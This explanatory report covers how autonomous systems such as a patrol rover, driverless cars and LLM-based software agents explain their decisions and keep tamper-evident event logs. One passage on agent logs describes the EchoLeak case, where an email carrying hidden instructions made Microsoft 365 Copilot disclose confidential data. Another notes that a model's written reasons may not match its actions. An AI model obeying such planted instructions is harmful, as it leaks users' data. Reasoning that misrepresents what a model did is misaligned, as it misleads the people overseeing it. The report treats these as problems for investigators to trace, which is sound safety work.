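The explainer already has everything it needs: the sensor data, the belief that an obstacle lay on the way to B, and the change of plan. The rover can answer that its sensors detected an obstacle between A and B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It could also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle.

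*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) shows how a program can compute such answers. The program starts from the agent's goal tree, which sets out the alternative ways of reaching each goal, and from the trace, the sequence of the agent's actions. If X is not in the trace, the answer to "why did you do X?" is "I didn't". Otherwise the program collects the desires, beliefs and "valuings" (roughly, preferences) that explain the action. The beliefs include the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach the action, except any that its own necessary earlier steps had brought about. They also include any conditions of rejected alternatives that the agent knew did not hold.

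For the rover, "the way to B is clear" belongs in the answer because it is a failed condition of a rejected alternative. Being at Waypoint A was also necessary, but the program leaves that out if the rover had to drive there earlier in the same plan. This filter matters because a complete list of necessary conditions would be useless to an operator.

The explanation traces the decision back only to the rover's belief. If the detector mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the rover would accurately explain a decision based on a false belief. The picture is useful because the operator can see in it that the obstacle was a shadow.

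### "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?"

In the second example, a nuclear inspector wants to check that the rover will not choose to break a safety rule. The inspector asks why it can't go to Waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. There is no past event to look up to answer this question.

The explainer passes the instruction "go to Waypoint X" to the agent as a dry run, in which the agent reasons about the instruction without moving the rover. The agent finds the relevant plan and checks its conditions. One condition requires the rover to stay at least 1 m from the drums, and the map shows that Waypoint X is closer than that, so the agent cannot carry out the plan. It returns the failed condition to the explainer, which tells the inspector that the waypoint is too close to a drum.

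An ordinary BDI agent would probably need to be modified for this. The explainer must be able to identify which plan the question refers to and start the agent's reasoning on demand. The dry run must also leave the agent's real goals and beliefs unchanged, or asking a question could alter the patrol.

The answer from a dry run covers only what the agent would choose. A rover that would never choose to go within 1 m of a drum could still end up there because of a late message or worn brakes. Within that limit, dry runs can also serve as tests, because engineers can put the same questions to the software in simulation before attaching it to a robot.

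### What the executive could still miss

In one of the three histories of the rover's stop, the planner commands the stop, and the executive has all the information needed to explain it. In another, the monitor's faulty sensor causes the stop, and the executive can explain it only if the monitor sends it a copy of the monitor's readings. Even if the monitor has to be independent, a one-way link could carry the copy without giving the executive any influence over the brakes.

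The late detection is harder. If the message reaches the executive a second late, it reaches the explainer late as well, and its contents may look correct. The explainer can detect the delay only if the detector stamps each message with the time of the image. The record therefore has to be designed so that "all of the system's information" includes when each piece originated.

### Loops for adapting and for explaining

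Two other designs are loops. One is MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. It comes from research on self-adaptive systems, which change their own settings or structure while running, and the basic loop goes back to IBM. If dust builds up on the rover's camera, the loop *monitors* the detector's confidence scores, *analyses* whether they have fallen too far, *plans* a response such as a wider margin around the drums, and *executes* it by changing the planner's settings. The shared *knowledge* might include the map and the history of scores.

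Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted this loop to produce explanations instead of changes in behaviour. Their version, MAB-EX, has four phases:

- **Monitor:** the program collects sensor data, the controllers' commands and possibly the user's reactions.
- **Analyse:** it decides whether anything needs explaining, either because someone has asked or because the system has departed from its earlier behaviour.
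- **Build:** it uses an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions, to find possible causes.
- **Explain:** it uses a model of the recipient to choose the wording, format and level of detail.

In one example, a driver has to stop before roadworks even though the works are in the other lane and the road ahead looks empty. A roadside controller has refused entry because another car is already coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass.

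Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways to build this explanation. The simpler is a tree with "vehicle stops" at its root and possible causes on its branches. Each cause has a ready-made sentence to display and a condition that the program can check against the system's variables. Engineers can add the tree with little or no change to the system, but someone who knows the system well must write it by hand and foresee every cause.

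The alternative is to run the system's own design rules as a program, with a reason attached to each rule. The program combines the reasons from the rules that applied. If the driver then asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the program searches earlier states for the event that caused the registration. It could also run the rules forward to estimate when the driver may pass. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* describes work on deriving explanation models from the specifications that engineers already write, using timed automata (models with states, events and clocks).

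Both ways work only if the model contains the behaviour in question. Blumreiter and colleagues concede that if it doesn't, the system cannot explain the behaviour at once, although experts or a learning program can update the model for next time. This is a serious weakness, because people most want explanations of events that surprise them, and some of those events will have surprised the designers too. If the rover's explanation model contained no late messages, it would fail when the operator most needed help.

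### Combining MAPE-K and BDI

Farrell and colleagues compare MAPE-K with BDI and find that the two complement each other. The last row applies their comparison to the rover's late detection.

| | MAPE-K | BDI |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Keeping the system stable and safe as conditions change | Pursuing goals and choosing between plans |
| What people can trace | What each stage of the loop received and produced | The beliefs, goals and plan behind an action |
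| Where information came from | Explicit, because monitoring is a separate stage | Often implicit: the agent has a belief, but its source may be unclear |
| The late detection | When the message arrived and what the loop did with it | The agent's belief that it had 1.5 m of room |

Someone investigating the late detection would want both the rover's belief, which shows why it kept going, and the monitoring stage's logs, which can show why the belief was out of date if they include the times.

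The 2026 report gives four patterns for combining the two:

| Pattern | How it works | What it could mean for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| BDI inside the loop | A BDI agent does the analysing and planning in a MAPE-K loop | The agent decides how to respond to the dusty camera and can report why |
| MAPE-K above BDI | A loop changes the agent's goals, plans or way of choosing between them | The loop removes distant waypoints from the patrol when the battery is low |
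| Layered control | A BDI agent switches between several loops, one for each mode of operation | The agent switches from patrolling to returning to base |
| BDI safety shell | An independent BDI agent blocks a controller's unsafe actions and explains why | The safety monitor reports the reading that made it brake |

Of the four patterns, the safety shell is the most attractive for the rover because it makes the least explainable component explain itself. But it would turn a simple distance check into a larger program, which engineers would have to verify. Farrell and colleagues leave formalising and verifying all four patterns to future research.

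### Driving models trained end to end

The designs so far assume that engineers can divide the decision-making into readable pieces, but many developers of driverless cars are moving away from that approach. In a modular driving system, engineers define what passes from one module to the next. An end-to-end system uses jointly trained neural networks to turn sensor data directly into the car's motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by a team at the chip company NVIDIA, presents the removal of hand-made interfaces as an advantage, since developers can then optimise the whole system together. However, an explainer would have drawn its information from those interfaces. Without them, it can still record the camera images and the resulting path, but there may be no list of obstacles or rejected plans to record in between.

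Alpamayo-R1 restores readable output by having a driving model write a reason for its actions. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that one model processes images and language and produces movements. A language model takes in images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason, such as that the car is stopping for a stop sign and cross traffic. A separate decoder then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds. Because the reason comes first, it can influence the path.

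The team trained the model on 700,000 labelled video segments. Each label ties one decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, to causes that were visible beforehand. Older collections of driving explanations included vague advice to be cautious and references to events that happened only later in the video. A later training stage rewarded the model for giving reasons that agreed with its path.

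Writing out its reasons seems to have improved the car's driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and more kinds of intermediate output. According to NVIDIA, it can produce a path, a written reason and a "meta-action" such as yield or stop. It can also answer questions about the scene and draw boxes around the objects it refers to, so a reviewer can check which pedestrian an answer is about. Meta-actions are especially useful for explanation because they partly restore the missing interface. A separate planner can use the decision, and a checking program can test whether the path matches it.

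A decoder generates the path from the model's internal representation, not from the text that accompanies it. Whether the reasons in that text are faithful is a separate question. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation across models between answering causal questions correctly and predicting the right path.

Other designs keep the reasoning but reduce or remove the text. In *CoT4AD*, Wang, Yu and Tang (2025) train a model with explicit steps for perception, questions, prediction and action, but the model reasons implicitly when driving. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) replaces written reasoning with vectors (lists of numbers) tied to a learned model of how the scene will develop. One motive is that a model may write "go left" and then turn right. Vectors may fit the car's actions more closely, but even if the car drives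 better, the system is less explainable because a passenger or investigator cannot read the vectors without further tools.

Farrell and colleagues suggest a more modest measure that suits learned components of any size. Engineers give each component a "contract" that lists its assumptions, operating range and confidence, and make the contract available to the rest of the system. The contract for the rover's detector might cover only certain light levels. The explainer still could not explain why the network detected an obstacle, but it could report that the aisle was too dark for the detection to be reliable.

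### What it costs

Delay is the best-measured drawback of written reasons. On the computer that NVIDIA used for its tests, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a reason and a path, and the version without reasons took 29. The model spent the extra 70 milliseconds writing 40 tokens, or word fragments. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for driving, so a slightly longer reason would have exceeded it. In 70 milliseconds a car at 30 m/s travels 2.1 m, while the rover covers only 3.5 cm. Written reasons are therefore much more practical on a slow robot, if it can carry a powerful enough computer.

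Developers are trying to reduce the delay. Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, observes that most of the written reasoning is routine continuation and only a small part responds to something unexpected. A design with a separate path for each cuts reasoning time about fourfold compared with the original Alpamayo planner. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests, as future work, writing reasons only in ambiguous or safety-critical situations. That would save time, but an investigator would have no written reason for what the model did in a situation it wrongly classed as routine.

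The central executive causes delay because every message has to pass through it. Luckcuck and colleagues would let components communicate directly, provided that the executive receives the same information at the same time. Messages would then no longer wait on the executive, but it would still have to receive a copy of all the data. Uncompressed colour video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second is about 187 megabytes a second for each camera.

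The review by Beyer and colleagues describes one way to reduce data traffic within a system. Houzé and colleagues attach a small explanatory component to each observable part of the system. Each component needs to send only summaries to a central component called Spotlight, which combines them. However, the local components have to discard data before anyone knows which question will come up.

A central executive is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, the rover loses both its decision-maker and its explainer, and the crash itself may go unexplained. The independent monitor can still stop the rover. Running the explainer on a separate processor with its own storage would preserve the account of what happened up to the crash, but it would require more hardware and add another connection that can fail.

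### What has been built

Luckcuck and colleagues propose the central executive in what they call a vision paper and leave its implementation to future work, so both waypoint conversations are illustrations of what a rover could say. MAB-EX is further along, but Beyer and colleagues describe it as still largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype. Of the 105 studies they reviewed, 24 met their definition of self-explainability, and many of those were only proofs of concept. Houzé's design has run in a smart home scenario, and other groups have tested their designs on a model car and in a driving simulator.

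Of the four combined patterns, BDI inside the loop is the most clearly demonstrated, using SUAVE, a test case in which an underwater robot inspects a pipeline. For MAPE-K above BDI, Farrell and colleagues point to working BDI agents for underwater vehicles and drones, to which engineers could add a MAPE-K loop. They match the safety shell to an existing nuclear inspection architecture that has a separate safety system. They give no example of layered control.

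The driving models are the most fully developed. NVIDIA's team used Alpamayo-R1 to drive a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention. Alpamayo 2 Super is available for commercial use, but NVIDIA presents it as a tool for cloud-based development, where it can generate training data and train smaller models that run in the car.

The explanations that are easiest to inspect come mostly from designs on paper, while the systems on the road give written reasons that are harder to link to the car's behaviour. The tree of causes is an exception. Before Blumreiter and colleagues adopted it, researchers had used it to answer questions from operators of autonomous underwater vehicles, and found that the answers improved the operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing and why. For a slow rover with few behaviours, a handwritten tree connected to all three components may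 be the most practical place to start.

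## What should an autonomous system record?

An explanation program connected to all three of the rover's components can answer an operator's questions within seconds of a stop, but an investigator who arrives a month later depends on the rover's event log, a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, decided and did. The usual model for this log is the flight data recorder. Larger aircraft have carried one since 1958 (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*), and modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters.

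Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that the recorder would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. The word "ethical" refers to the decision to fit the recorder, not to what it does. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the Ethical Black Box for robots*, its developers think it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact with people, without such a recorder.

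*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the proposal but left open which data the recorder should store, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

### The draft standard

In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published a first draft of an open standard, which anyone may read and implement without paying a fee. It covers social robots, but most of it would suit the rover. It defines three types of record:

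| Record | Number | Contents | On the rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and maker, the recorder's name and version, and a person to contact; optionally the robot's version, serial number and operator | Which rover this is and whom to call |
| "Data data" | One | How many robot data records the log holds, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest | How far back the log goes |
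| Robot data | As many as fit | Readings, movements, commands and decisions | Distance readings, wheel positions, the planner's decisions |

When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data record, so it always holds the most recent stretch of operation.

The robot data fields include battery level, readings from several kinds of sensor, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands and the robot's replies. A decision field holds a four-digit code for what the robot chose to do and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and stores code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The rover could use this field to record that the planner decided to stop because the route was blocked, which is roughly what levels 3 and 4 of IEEE 7001 require.

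However, every field for a sensor, an actuator or a decision is optional. A recorder could follow the draft and store little more than the time, so the rover's contract would have to list the compulsory fields. Manufacturers also choose what each decision code means, so an investigator would need their list of codes to understand the decisions.

The developers tried the ethical black box on real machines. Two Robohub articles describe early versions. *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) covers Winfield's first, written in Python for the two-wheeled e-puck robot, and *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports tests of another on the MIRO robot. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) fitted one to a powered suit that helps the wearer lift loads. Once a second it sent 12 values to a laptop: muscle-sensor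 readings, the resulting decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

During a staged accident, the team disconnected the suit's power and every value dropped to zero, which investigators correctly interpreted as a power failure. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, which left another of their findings uncertain. Zero is a poor marker for missing data because it can also be a real measurement. The rover's log should distinguish a distance reading of 0 m from a failed sensor.

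A robot's own data may not be enough either. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned a recorder for a robot that helps an elderly person at home, and expected it to need data from the building's sensors as well as from the robot. For the rover, the additional data might come from the waste store's fixed radiation monitors and door records.

### When to record, and how often

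A recorder can run continuously or save data only when an event such as a hard stop triggers it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) contrasts flight data recorders, which typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, with car recorders, which may hold as little as 30 seconds. Triggered recording saves space, but designers have to foresee which events will matter. If the trigger is the safety monitor's brake command, for example, the recorder will save nothing when the monitor fails to brake.

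The time before the trigger matters because that is when the causes occur. Recording the previous thirty seconds would capture the late detection in the third history of the rover's stop, but not the messages getting slower all afternoon or the monitor's sensor drifting for weeks. The time afterwards matters too. In the imagined accident Winkle and colleagues used for planning, an elderly woman falls and the robot fails to call for help, so much of the useful evidence comes from after the fall.

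The sampling rate determines the shortest event an investigator can see. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every 2 seconds by default, and camera images every 10 seconds if the robot moves slowly. At 0.5 m/s, the rover travels 1 m between sensor records and 5 m between images. Its required distance from the drums is also 1 m, so it could cover that distance between two sensor records. The one-second delay in the third history could also begin and end between two records. Recording ten times a second would reduce the distance traveled between records to 5 cm.

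Some things are better recorded when they happen than at fixed intervals. The draft already specifies this for users' commands, and the rover should also record messages between its components this way. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder for hospital transport robots that can also ignore insignificant changes in a signal. This saves space, but a gap in the log could then mean either that nothing significant changed or that the sensor had stopped working. Occasionally recording that the sensor still works would distinguish the two cases.

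*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns that excessive logging can slow a robot down. The draft requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, which must not affect the robot's operation. This conflicts with one of the draft's suggested uses, answering a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read the recorder to answer. The rover could avoid the conflict by sending a second copy of the data to its explanation program.

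### Clocks, versions and commands

Timestamps from different clocks can mislead. If the detector's clock is one second ahead of the planner's, a picture taken at noon is stamped one second past noon. If the message then arrives a second late, the log shows no delay. Under the draft, each robot data record stores both the recorder's time and the robot's time, so an investigator can work out the difference. A robot with several computers has several clocks, though, so the rover would need to synchronise them and log the remaining error.

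An investigator also needs to know what each timestamp refers to. The hospital recorder keeps a message's own timestamp if it has one and otherwise uses the time it received the message, which would hide a delay. The rover should record when the detector sent its report and when the planner received it, as well as the time of the picture, which the explainer already needs. Those three times would show whether the one-second delay occurred in the detector or on the way to the planner.

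Software versions are easy to store but hard to reconstruct later. The draft has an optional field for the robot's version but none for the version of a learned model, although manufacturers can add fields. It also allows only one meta data record, so if an engineer updated the rover's detector on Tuesday, a log covering that week would contain decisions by two detectors under one description. A better log would add a record whenever the detector, the planner's rules, the monitor's settings or the map changed.

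Commands and their results need separate fields because machines do not always carry out commands. The draft has one field for the value the controller demanded from an actuator and another for the value the actuator reached, but its sample records contain only the actual values. If the monitor commands the brakes on and the wheels keep turning, the fault lies somewhere between the command and the wheels. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the rover braked if the record held only the command, or that the monitor did nothing if it held only the wheel speed.

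### The rover's storage

Suppose the rover writes ten 500-byte decision records a second and its camera produces compressed video at 5 Mbit/s. The records take up 18 MB an hour, and the video takes up 2.25 GB, 125 times as much. A 64 GB memory card could hold about 148 days of decision records or 28 hours of video.

Five hundred bytes is room for about 60 numbers, enough for the detector's report, the planner's decision and reason, the monitor's reading, the commands, the wheel speeds and the times of each. The two kinds of data answer different questions:

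| Question | Decision records alone | Video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which component commanded the stop? | Yes | No |
| Did the detection reach the planner late? | Yes, if the record includes both times | No |
| Was there really an obstacle? | No, only that the detector reported one | Usually, if it was in view |
| Was the monitor's reading wrong? | No, only what the reading was | No, because the reading is missing |
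| Did a person step into the aisle? | Only if the detector reported it | Yes, if the person was in view |

The fourth row needs both, because an investigator can find the faulty sensor in the second history only by comparing the reading with the video. Winfield and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot that takes spoken orders should ideally record both the raw sound and the speech recogniser's text, so that an investigator can distinguish what the person said from how the robot interpreted it.

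If the company can keep only one, it should keep the decision records, which identify the component behind the stop in all three histories. It could not then check those records against the scene. A compromise is to keep still pictures instead of video. The draft's example picture is about 307 kB, so one every 10 seconds would take about 110 MB an hour, or twice that in the draft's text-based format.

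### Retention and survival

Recorders can overwrite useful data too soon, as cockpit voice recorders have. In the United States, these had to hold 30 minutes of audio until 2008 and 2 hours after that. According to Airways' *U.S. Mandates 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted more than a dozen accidents and incidents since 2003 in which the recorder had already erased audio that would have helped. In February 2026, the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft covered by the rule.

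The rover's 28 hours of video would meet the new minimum, but if the rover stopped on a Friday evening and then resumed its patrol, video of the stop would be overwritten before anyone looked on Monday. A trigger can prevent this by protecting the video around each unplanned stop while the rover keeps recording continuously. Two minutes of video per stop takes only 75 MB, so the card could hold hundreds of these clips.

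The log also has to survive the accident. Flight recorders have rugged housings, but the draft standard doesn't cover hardware. Mitrevski and colleagues want the recorder to have its own power supply. If the rover's recorder shared the main battery, a power failure would end the log and leave no record of the cause. Mitrevski and colleagues' robots copy their data to a central server when they return to charge, but until then the only copy is on the robot. The rover's decision records need only 40 kbit/s, so it could send them out of the store continuously if the wireless signal allowed. Video would be much harder to send.

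### Tampering and privacy

After an accident, the people who hold the log may have reason to change it. The draft specifies that each record have a non-cryptographic checksum, a short value computed from the record's contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can recompute it to hide the change.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a stronger method, designed for software agents, that would also work on a robot. Each record eᵢ contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the record before it:

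prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Here H is a function that turns any record into a short value, its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same fingerprint. If someone edits an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next one. In tests on a 10,000-event log, this chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last record because no later record holds its fingerprint. Computing a combined fingerprint for every 100 records revealed those changes too.

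An operator could still write an entire false log with its own consistent chain. To prevent this, the recorder regularly publishes its latest combined fingerprint somewhere the operator cannot alter it. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, but they note that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one in advance, which the rover's owner and its regulator could easily do. The whole method took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is not a strong reason to leave it out. It cannot correct a false record or recover an event that never reached the recorder.

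Controlling access to the records is a harder problem, because the rover's video shows workers and a home robot may record private conversations. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of 1,000 without revealing the rest. This works if the operator cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

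Who may use the data, and for what, also affects whether people accept the recorder. Winfield and colleagues explain that investigators of major air accidents may use the data they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. The ethical black box was originally proposed partly to help establish responsibility. Both purposes are reasonable, but a worker who expects the log to be used in a disciplinary hearing has a reason to obstruct recording, so the rover's owner should settle the permitted uses before recording begins.

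### Logs for software agents

Many autonomous systems are now software agents built on language models. The model writes requests to other programs, known as tools, that search the web, edit files or send email. Code around the model, often called scaffolding, assembles its input, passes on its requests and applies checks. As with the rover, an investigator who sees only one component's output may miss the cause.

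Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep:

| Category | What to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer's and user's prompts, outside content such as web pages, the model's written reasoning and actions, the inputs and outputs of each piece of scaffolding, and timestamps | A web page contained an instruction that diverted the agent |
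| System documentation | The exact model and system version, settings, training methods and a log of changes | The fault appeared after an update |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, how the agent gained access to it, its state before and after use, and any errors | The agent had more access than the task required |

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why autonomous systems need records. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The activity logs might help distinguish these two failures, which would need different repairs.

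Full logs contain personal information, so Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted versions in incident reports and giving the complete logs to investigators who ask. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. It had agreed with some customers to store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention where an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts.

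*Agent Flight Recorder* defines eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, what actually ran, what changed, where the information came from, which code versions were in use, and who delegated the task. It separates proposed from executed actions for the same reason the robot standard separates demanded from actual wheel positions.

The eight fields exclude the model's written reasoning by design, though Ezell and colleagues want to keep it. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging it. Ezell and colleagues accept that the reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its output. It still seems better to store the reasoning in encrypted form where contracts allow, because investigators cannot recover it later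 if it was not stored, and they can give it little weight if they doubt it.

Records of permission are often missing. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,980 published runs from τ-bench, a set of test tasks in which agents must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. None of the 26 tools recorded approvals, although in 52.5% of the runs the user had given permission in the conversation before the change. The collections of runs it examined also lacked timestamps. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a bare log of actions can show that an agent used its authority, but not whether that authority was still valid or whether a person had a real chance to intervene. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) would help show whether the authority was valid, because it links each tool call to a session, a plan, a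 permission token and the version of the policy that allowed it.

Even a complete log of tool calls can miss the step where things went wrong. For example, when a conversation grows too long, the scaffolding may replace the older part with a summary that omits an instruction such as "don't email anyone outside the company". The log would show the forbidden email but not the lost instruction. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) therefore record the input and output whenever information moves between an agent's prompt, its history, its long-term memory and the outside world.

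In one study, researchers introduced faults into 120 runs and tried to trace each back to the exact step that caused it. Logs of tool calls alone were enough in 16.7% of runs, while the full records were enough in 98.3%. Without the fields that link each piece of information to its source, the latter figure fell to 48.3%. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so real incidents would probably give a lower figure than 98.3%. The gap still suggests that tool calls alone are a poor basis for an investigation, and the extra records averaged only 524 bytes each.

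Links between records are easy to lose. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave language models saved logs in which a banking agent cited its sources by labels such as "in-3", and asked which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases the answer depended on a table matching labels to records, which they had withheld. One model, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of these cases, and 22 of its answers were correct. An investigator could not rely on those 22 answers, because the evidence supplied did not show which record each label referred to. The table takes little space and should be saved with the logs, as should the list of the rover's decision codes.

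### What a log leaves unexplained

A log shows only what passed through the interfaces that engineers chose to record. If a software agent changes a file without going through the recorded tools, the log will not show the change, even if the log's fingerprints match.

The log also does not explain why a learned component produced its output. Suppose the rover's detector reports an obstacle where there is only a shadow. The log can contain the picture, the report and the detector's confidence without showing what in the picture caused the mistake. The draft standard's reason field helps with the planner's readable rules but not with a neural network.

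An engineer could also paint the shadow out of the picture and rerun the detector to see whether it still reports an obstacle. This requires the same version of the detector and the original picture it received. The compressed video may not be enough, because it is about 300 times smaller than uncompressed footage from a typical high-definition camera and may have lost the detail that misled the detector. The rover could therefore keep the original picture for each detection that led to a stop.

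Language models are harder to rerun. Yun and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness when they ran their banking agents, but warn that a model on a provider's servers may still give different outputs for the same input. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators access to the same model version in the same software environment, including the model's internal workings if necessary. If the developer has deleted that version, investigators can still establish from the log that the agent sent the email, but they can't run the test that might show why.

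## How do fail-safes help or hinder the explanation of a failure?

In two of the three histories of the rover's stop, the safety monitor applied the brakes. The monitor is a fail-safe, a mechanism that brings a system to a safer state when it detects a fault or the system leaves its intended conditions. An investigator has to explain both the original fault and the fail-safe's response, which may have preserved or disturbed the evidence of the fault.

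### Four mechanisms

The rover's monitor is an independent safety system that runs in parallel with the main controller. It doesn't use the planner's output, so a fault in the planner cannot disable it. For the same reason, the monitor's own record can show that the rover came too close to a drum, but not why.

Another design, often called a Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, usually by mathematical proof. A runtime monitor, a program that checks the running system against stated rules, switches between them:

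1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a new speed and direction.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over. It may do nothing more than brake in a straight line.
5. The complex controller regains control when stated conditions hold again, or when a person allows it.

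Take a machine at distance d from a drum, moving towards it at speed v. If the simple controller needs t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, the switch must happen while

d − vt − v²/(2a) ≥ 1 m

Because the monitor acts on a prediction, it switches to the fail-safe before anything has visibly gone wrong. An operator who sees the machine brake while it still has plenty of room may think it has malfunctioned unless the monitor also reports its prediction.

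Drones often have a return-to-home function. One of Farrell and colleagues' case studies is a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning doesn't work and the radio signal can fail. If the signal fails, the drone has to retrace its path and land by itself. The engineers analysed hazards that included hitting the mine's structure and, at worst, causing a fire or an explosion. The return flight has a drawback for investigators because it takes the drone away from where the fault occurred.

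When a driverless car detects a fault or a collision, it often manoeuvres to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The car assesses how serious the problem is, chooses a place to stop and drives there. The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, an industry document that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal in any objective sense.

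The rover's monitor needs one distance reading to decide to brake. To pull over, a car needs a correct account of what has just happened, a map of the lanes and the positions of the people nearby, so it depends on many of the components that may have just failed.

### Stopping or carrying on

Some fail-safes stop the machine, and others let it keep running with reduced function. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used both. Its five "degraded states" appear in an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) published in redacted form with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

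| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless hidden fault | Works normally until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
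| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

As the faults get worse, the car has fewer options for where to stop. But a car in DS2 may be harder to investigate than one in DS5, because it keeps driving almost normally and people at the roadside can't see that anything has changed. If the rover responded to a dusty camera by patrolling at half speed, its log would have to record when and why the limit began, or an investigator might look for a fault in the wheels.

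### What an investigator gains and loses

A fail-safe helps an investigation by limiting the harm, which leaves more of the machine intact to examine. It also marks when some part of the system detected unacceptable conditions, so the investigator can work backwards from there. It can also protect records. For example, an unplanned stop saves the surrounding two minutes of the rover's video from being overwritten.

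The time mark shows when danger arose only if the stop was warranted. In the second history, the monitor's sensor was faulty, so the stop marks a false reading rather than any danger to the drums.

A fail-safe that works can also hide the original fault. In the third history, the monitor stopped the rover at the distance limit, and no harm followed. If the operator restarts the rover each time, detections could keep arriving late for months before anyone looks for the delay.

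Some fail-safes damage the evidence directly. An emergency stop that disconnects the battery can also end the log. Restarting the computers to clear a fault can erase the data in their memory. A machine that moves after an accident changes the scene and can injure people. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

### The Cruise collision

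At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was driving itself through San Francisco. When a traffic light turned green, the car set off across a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The Cruise car's software predicted that she would leave its lane in time, so the car kept accelerating. The paths that it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide. Koopman combined the timelines in the two published reports, and the main events were these:

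| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
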